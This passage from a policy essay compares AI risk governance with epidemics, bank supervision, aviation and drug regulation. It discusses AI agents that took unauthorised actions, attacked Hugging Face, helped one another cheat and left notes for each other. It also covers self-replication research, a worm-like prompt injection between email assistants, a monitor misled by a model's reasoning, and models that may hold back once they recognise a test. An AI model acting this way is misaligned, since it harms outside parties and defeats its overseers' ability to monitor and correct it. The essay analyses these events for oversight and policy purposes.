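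Both diagnoses seem right. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Better isolation would not have helped there, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is an improvement, but isolation is just as necessary with a 30% failure rate.

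In pandemic terms, these incidents were leaks that didn't spread. Each run involved a single copy of a model, which never tried to work with others or hide its actions. Open Magazine's *Claude Found the Internet* points out that Claude didn't copy itself onto the internet or try to escape from Anthropic.

The incidents also showed how slow surveillance can be. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. Its search of about 141,000 records found three incidents but missed the fourth, which had happened in January and came to light in August. A wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious. This resembles a hospital testing stored blood samples after hearing of an outbreak elsewhere. The tests tell doctors what happened, but a highly contagious disease would have had seven months to spread.

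### How an epidemic grows

Epidemiologists describe spread with the *reproduction number*, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. It is the counterpart of a reactor's multiplication factor, k. If R is 3, 100 cases lead to 300 new ones, then 900, and the fifth generation has 24,300. If R is 0.9, the fifth generation has 59. An outbreak dies out if R is below the threshold of 1, even though some people continue to catch the disease.

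Immunity lowers R. Suppose each case would infect three people in a population with no immunity. If two of those three are immune, each case infects only one other and the outbreak stops growing. In general, if a share *v* of the population is immune, R falls to R × (1 − *v*), and this is below 1 when

*v* > 1 − 1/R

If each infected person would infect three others in a population with no immunity (an R of 3), 67% of people must be immune to stop the disease from spreading. For measles, with an R of around 15, the share is 93%. If a vaccine protects only 80% of those who receive it, stopping a disease with an R of 3 requires vaccinating 83% of people. Above the threshold, even people who can't have the vaccine get some protection, because they are less likely to meet someone who is infected.

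Surveillance and quarantine can have the same effect as immunity. R is roughly the number of contacts a day, times the chance that a contact leads to infection, times the number of days a case stays infectious. If a program tries to enter ten computers a day, succeeds 2% of the time and runs on each computer for 20 days before someone removes it, its R is 10 × 0.02 × 20 = 4. Owners could stop the spread by making more than 75% of computers immune, or by finding and removing the program within four days, which brings R down to 0.8. They could also protect half the computers and remove the program within nine days.

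Computer worms, programs that copy themselves across a network, already spread like this. In January 2003 the Slammer worm doubled its numbers about every eight and a half seconds at first. It reached most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000 in all. Nobody could have organised a quarantine in ten minutes. Immunity could have worked, because Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier, but too few owners had installed it.

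### Copies, instructions and habits

An AI system that copied itself would be far larger than a computer worm. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes, while the weights of a large model take up about a terabyte and need expensive chips to run. The copies would therefore spread more slowly and leave larger traces, such as electricity use and bills for rented chips.

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR describe how such spread might work. AI agents outside anyone's control would earn money, probably through crime as well as honest work, and use it to buy computing power for more copies. They would also have to avoid being shut down. The researchers found no decisive barrier to the agents becoming very numerous.

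The threshold in this account is partly financial. If a copy earns $3 an hour and its chips cost $2, the population can grow, but if it earns $1, the population shrinks. Banks and chip rental companies could therefore slow the spread by checking who their customers are, much as public health officials close the places where a disease spreads fastest. Stolen computing power would weaken this remedy because the agents wouldn't have to pay for it.

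The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025), by Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues, tests four abilities that a model needs to replicate itself: obtaining resources, getting hold of its weights, running a copy on new computers and keeping that copy running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. It had trouble passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies. In December 2025, the institute reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%.

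A 60% success rate on separate, simplified tasks can overstate an agent's chance of replicating. If replication took four independent steps, each with a 60% chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed about 13% of the time. But an agent can retry failed steps, and the models in these tests are now old. Models from 2026 have broken into real companies without anyone directing them to, so the 2025 results are best read as a minimum.

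In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models had copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The models already had access to their own weights, on computers where they were allowed to act. Copying a file and starting a program is the easy part of self-replication, and the experiment did not test whether a copy could pay for its own computing or avoid being found and shut down.

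Anthropic's policy has moved away from treating the ability to replicate as a trigger for stricter protections. In 2023 a model that completed half of a set of replication tasks would have needed level 3 protections. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that the ability didn't justify those protections and made it a "checkpoint" that would lead to more testing. None of the thresholds in the current policy is specifically about replication, even though the policy is modelled on the handling of germs, which are dangerous because they replicate. The change is defensible, since an AI working inside a major company could do great harm without copying itself.

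Text can also spread between AI systems. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this in a laboratory with text that caused each AI email assistant it reached to send it to others. The assistants stayed on their developers' servers, so securing the model weights would not have prevented the spread.

Habits can also spread between AI agents. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had first helped one another cheat. It is hard to tell how much of that cheating spread from one agent to another, because the agents had the same incentives and some might have cheated anyway.

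Suppose each cheating agent passed the habit to 40% of the agents it could influence. R would be 0.8 with two contacts and 1.2 with three, so one more contact per agent would be enough to make a fading habit spread. This suggests a simple form of quarantine in which each agent sees only the other agents whose work it needs.

People vary in their resistance to a disease, but AI agents that are copies of one model largely share the same weaknesses. If a company runs 10,000 copies, nearly all of them may resist a bad habit, or nearly all may pick it up. Mixing models from different developers would help, provided that the models didn't learn the same weakness from similar training. Retraining the shared model would also help, because it could protect every copy at once, whereas people have to be vaccinated individually.

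### Repair as immunity

Repairing software before anyone attacks it is the closest thing to a vaccine against AI-driven cyberattacks, and AI has made it much easier to find the flaws. Anthropic uses Claude to look for flaws in widely used open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The company reports them privately to the *maintainers*, the often unpaid people who look after each program, and gives them time to publish a fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The table compares figures that Openwall (2026) quoted in May with Anthropic's (2026) figures for November.

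| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a published fix | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported flaws without a known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of flaws with a fix doubled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog even if no new reports arrived. The bottleneck also seems to have shifted toward maintainers. In May, Anthropic said the bottleneck was the time people needed to check Claude's findings before reporting them. By November, it had sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers with a warning that some might be false alarms, so maintainers had to do more of the checking as well as write the fixes.

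These figures may overstate the danger. Some of the flaws are minor, and the security firm VulnCheck noted that Claude rated flaws as more severe than outside reviewers did. VulnCheck also criticised Anthropic's public list of findings for missing references.

A published software fix protects nobody until people install it. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* reports Anthropic's view that writing and installing fixes quickly is now harder than finding the flaws. Phones and web browsers mostly update themselves, so one company can protect a billion devices in days, faster than any vaccination campaign. Hospital scanners and factory controllers often go unpatched for years because their owners fear that an update will break something. The WannaCry worm disrupted English hospitals in May 2017, two months after Microsoft released a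 fix.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Vaccines don't have this problem, because a virus can't study them. AI speeds up this comparison of code as well, so owners have less and less time to install an update.

The formula 1 − 1/R is less reassuring here than for measles. It assumes that the disease reaches people at random, so most of its contacts are with people who are immune. Suppose that a worm has an R of 4 and owners have repaired 800 of 1,000 computers. If the worm picks targets at random, R falls to 0.8 and it dies out. If it can detect from outside which computers still have the flaw, it targets only the other 200, and R stays near 4 until few of them are left to infect. The 800 repairs then give almost no protection to the computers that haven't been repaired.

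Some defences don't depend on finding every flaw. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that it will become harder to restrict what AI can do as more developers build capable models, so societies must also learn to avoid, withstand and repair the harm. For cyberattacks, this means keeping backups offline and requiring more than a password to log in. To guard against an engineered virus, companies that make DNA can screen orders, and governments can stockpile masks and prepare to make vaccines quickly. These measures work just as well whether the attacker used a stolen model, a published one or no AI at all. They are slow and expensive to introduce, and they limit the damage from misuse without making any model safer.

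### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

A virus changes by accident, and people's defences determine which changes survive. A capable AI system might recognise a quarantine and wait for it to end, which a virus can't do, so the reproduction number, R, is a poor guide to what the system will do next. If officials measured an R of 0.5 this month, the agents could be deliberately holding back.

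An AI system's reasoning may also mislead the people or programs that monitor it, a problem that tests for germs don't have. When Anthropic ran its monitors on the records of its test incidents, one that looked for dangerous reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened did catch the behaviour reliably, so defenders have reason to judge an agent by its actions as well as its writing.

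But because an AI can reason, developers can also try to influence its decisions, which is impossible with a pathogen. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack when it understood that the target was real, though this may have been luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic replayed the same situation. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic also found that extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning, so developers can work on the agent itself as well as on containing it. People who think of AI only as a pathogen will tend to put all their effort into containment.

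AI also differs from a pathogen in that companies release it on purpose. A laboratory that studies Ebola has no customers for the virus, and its staff succeed if nothing gets out. An AI company earns money by giving as many people as possible access to its models, and those people give the models access to their email, code and bank accounts. Containment can protect the weights and the tests, but someone still has to decide what a model may do for its users.

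Public health methods are also little help against harms that come from widespread, voluntary use of AI. When an employer replaces its staff with AI and its competitors follow, the practice spreads from company to company much as an infection does. But inspectors would find nothing wrong at any of these companies, and most would refuse the equivalent of a vaccine, a safeguard that kept them from adopting the practice.

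## Comparisons with banks, aircraft and medicines

In the autumn of 2026, American AI companies accepted several new safeguards, including outside evaluators, auditors and board committees, which are ordinary at banks and aircraft makers. Most of the new safeguards have little connection to reactors, races or epidemics, so catastrophe metaphors may have shaped them less than the public debate suggests.

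Fear of catastrophe seems to explain the urgency of Amodei's proposals better than their design. He wrote his September essay out of alarm at self-improving AI and the attack on Hugging Face, but the first step he proposed was placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. He cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. In November he listed five principles for a law. Risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators would be familiar to bankers, while speed limits and pacing fit the runaway metaphor. Hatz notes that Europe's AI Act draws on product safety law.

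Even the bank comparison may have come after outside review had begun. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year. Amodei may simply have wanted a familiar name for a larger version of this practice.

### How the three models work

Government examiners work all year in the offices of the largest American banks. They can see each bank's records, and they rate its capital, loans, management, earnings, ready cash and exposure to market swings. When they find a fault, they set a deadline for fixing it. If the bank does nothing, the regulator can fine it, remove its managers or restrict its business. Ordinary regulators sometimes impose speed limits too. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing, after the bank's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers'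 permission. The limit lasted seven years.

An aircraft maker needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for the design, the factory and each aircraft. Engineers must expect no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Test flights can't practically confirm a rate that low. After *n* hours without a failure, the maker can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n* per hour, so it would need three billion hours of flights without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from how often individual parts fail. If a part and its independent backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

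After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board looks for the causes and recommends changes. It is independent of the FAA and can't order changes itself. The FAA can order them, and it can ground every aircraft of the same type.

A drug company has to prove that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. It tests the medicine on animals, then on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds and often thousands of patients. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the company can conclude only that it affects fewer than about one person in 1,000, by the same 3/*n* rule. Monitoring therefore continues after approval. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

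### Evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive details but can't veto their reports. Under the older terms, Anthropic could block publication altogether, though it didn't use that right when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed its work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

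A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares the terms of some of these arrangements with those of bank examiners.

| Who | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, older terms | One internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or cut anything |
| METR at Anthropic, since October | Six people with employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can require cuts, and METR can disclose them |
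| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request cuts, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models | OpenAI can request cuts; no results on models it uses only internally |
| Examiners at a large bank | The bank's records, permanently | The law keeps their reports confidential |

Bank examiners publish less than any of the AI evaluators, but they have little need to, because they can call on a regulator that can give banks orders. An AI evaluator's main power is to tell the public, so each limit on publication weakens it more than the same limit would weaken a bank examiner.

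The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most damaging, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so the committee, but not the public, would read about a similar model. Under another restriction, Apollo's evaluators can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently.

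In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-level access. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but thinks OpenAI has retreated from Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. One useful provision, which places little burden on OpenAI, is that Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

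Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the bank comparison even for Anthropic's more generous terms, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only such authority as Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them, ties that might require an accountant to decline an audit.

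The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is serious but not decisive. In its first weeks inside the company, METR said publicly that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. A captive evaluator would probably have kept that quiet. METR also has its own funding, and in August it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. A bank can't refuse its examiners entry, whereas Anthropic's commitment to give access is voluntary, and Amodei wants governments to make such access compulsory.

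Access also makes evaluators a target, because a spy who can't break into Anthropic may try METR instead. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems. It believes they got nothing sensitive.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its dramatic name, the accord contains voluntary promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the signatories consider the accord "morally binding" and that it leaves room for later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day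 of accelerating ambition*, more critically summarizes the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
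- **By 31 January 2027**, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face. The controls apparently respond to that incident, and they borrow their methods from company law, under which listed companies use auditors and independent committees to check their accounts.

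Financial audits have a troubled history. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about as much from consulting for the energy company Enron as from auditing it, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted such consulting and created a public body to inspect auditors, but the accord has no equivalent body.

It also puts the steps in an odd order, because companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to finish writing their own standards. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Still, an auditor who finds that a company breaks its own rules gives the board something specific to act on, which most boards have not had.

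### An aviation agency for AI

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei goes well beyond the accord. He thinks today's AI is best compared to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He wants an agency like the FAA. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to pass outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release.

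Either a public agency or private organisations could do the testing, with the government authorising and inspecting the private ones. The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning about delegating such work. Boeing's own employees did much of the FAA's checking of the plane, which had a program that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two crashes less than five months apart killed 346 people. Amodei's testers would be outsiders, but AI companies might look for the most lenient one, so the government would still need enough experts to notice.

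He is less supportive of the timetable for approving medicines. He says a typical drug takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he wants to shorten that because AI may soon produce far more candidate drugs. A similar wait would make little sense for AI models, which companies replace every few months.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none was law on 4 December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) says that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in which of the older models they resemble:

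- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form. Its regulator would be the least like the FAA, which has a thick book of them.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, as with medicines.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, as at banks. It would make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

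Requiring approval only before release leaves a serious gap for AI. An unreleased drug in a company's freezer harms nobody, but an AI company uses a new model in its own research long before customers see it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A slow approval process might also lengthen the time when only the company's staff use a model. The SAFE AI Act deals with this better because its evaluators would already be inside the company.

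Its weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened in January, they would begin in the middle of 2028. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January, including the AI Kill Switch Act, will have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

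### What the routines do well, and what they need

An official might use a kill switch only once in a career and discover then that it doesn't work. Bank examiners do their job every day, so people learn which parts of it work and which don't, and small corrections add up. American passenger airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, after decades in which investigators found the causes of accidents and the FAA ordered repairs.

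Routine inspection works best when inspectors know what can go wrong. Much of the FAA's rulebook is based on how earlier aircraft failed. OpenAI intended the agents in its cybersecurity tests to work alone, so inspectors using a checklist based on its plans would probably not have checked whether the agents were leaving one another notes. Next year's checklists will cover this, but a new model may fail in some other way.

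Learning from accidents also requires many small ones. AI now has them, including the dozens of violations that METR collected before the summer. But an AI model may be out of date before anyone finishes investigating what went wrong, whereas an aircraft design flies for decades. People also have to report their mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which gives them some protection from penalties. An AI company that admits a mistake may make it easier for someone to sue it.

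In July METR set out the questions an outside investigation of a misaligned model should answer and the access it might need. Soon afterwards, its researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission and within limits OpenAI set, whereas air crash investigators don't need an airline's permission.

The regulator also has to be able to judge the product. An FAA engineer can calculate the load on a wing, but METR reports that much of the unpublished evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, told reporters that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

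Medicines offer some hope because a trial can measure what a drug does to people whether or not the regulator understands why. Doctors had prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it works. Testers can likewise measure how often a model misbehaves without understanding its weights. The comparison fails if the model recognises the test, because it may then behave differently, whereas a pill has the same effect in or out of a trial. This is one of Apollo's reasons for distrusting tests run just before release.

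### A bank run and a bad pill

A sudden loss of control would test these routines much as a bank run does. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had foreseen much of the trouble but hadn't made the bank fix it. Once the run began, depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day, and the supervisors acted too slowly to make a difference.

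An embedded evaluator could do better during the build-up. OpenAI's agents began leaving one another notes in May, before the July attack. An outsider who saw the notes then and had the standing to ask about them would have had weeks to get the tests stopped. An evaluator who can only publish a report could not help in the final hours, when the government would need the power to halt a system at once, as in the AI Kill Switch Act, and people ready to use it.

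Aviation's failure-rate calculations are also hard to apply to AI because they depend on parts failing independently. Suppose two monitors each miss one dangerous action in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same action one time in 10,000. If the second monitor misses half of what the first one misses, perhaps because both learned from similar data, both miss one in 200, so 50 of every 10,000 dangerous actions get through instead of one. Another difference is that the aviation industry can learn what caused a crash and carry on, whereas nobody could investigate a successful AI takeover.

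A regulator that approves AI models one at a time can miss slow harms, as treaty inspectors can, because each model may pass its own test. The same can happen with medicines. The Food and Drug Administration approved OxyContin in 1995, and the drug did relieve pain, but addiction spread over the following years through the way companies sold such painkillers and doctors prescribed them.

Before the 2008 crisis, many banks looked sound individually but held similar mortgage investments, so they got into trouble together. Congress responded in 2010 by creating a council of regulators to watch for risks across the whole financial system. A similar body for AI could track how many hospitals and power companies depend on the same model, and require them to keep a backup. These measures would help with widespread small failures but would do much less about gradual disempowerment, because no regulator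 has a rule for how much of an economy should still need people.

### Nuclear power as an ordinary industry

Defenders of the nuclear comparison can reply that nuclear power depends on the same routines. The American nuclear regulator licenses each power station and keeps resident inspectors there, much as bank regulators do at large banks. Engineers calculate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. The relevant contrast is between nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and people who speak of "nuclear-style" rules for AI often don't say which they mean.

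Amodei treats the comparisons with aircraft and with nuclear materials as stages. He thinks the most powerful systems may eventually look less like aircraft and more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into a weapon, and that they would then need stricter rules. He doesn't want to write those rules yet. Waiting is reasonable if the change comes with enough warning, but his own essays argue that AI advances much faster than Congress acts.

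Unlike aviation, nuclear power can't learn mainly from disasters, because there are too few reactors and a bad accident does too much damage. Its operators therefore have to study near misses. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio and misled the operators, who realised what was wrong in time. The lesson didn't reach the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the same kind of valve stuck open in March 1979 and about half the core melted. Within a year, the companies that ran American reactors had set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share reports of such events.

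AI companies have no equivalent and would benefit from one. Anthropic didn't look for break-ins by its own models until after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.
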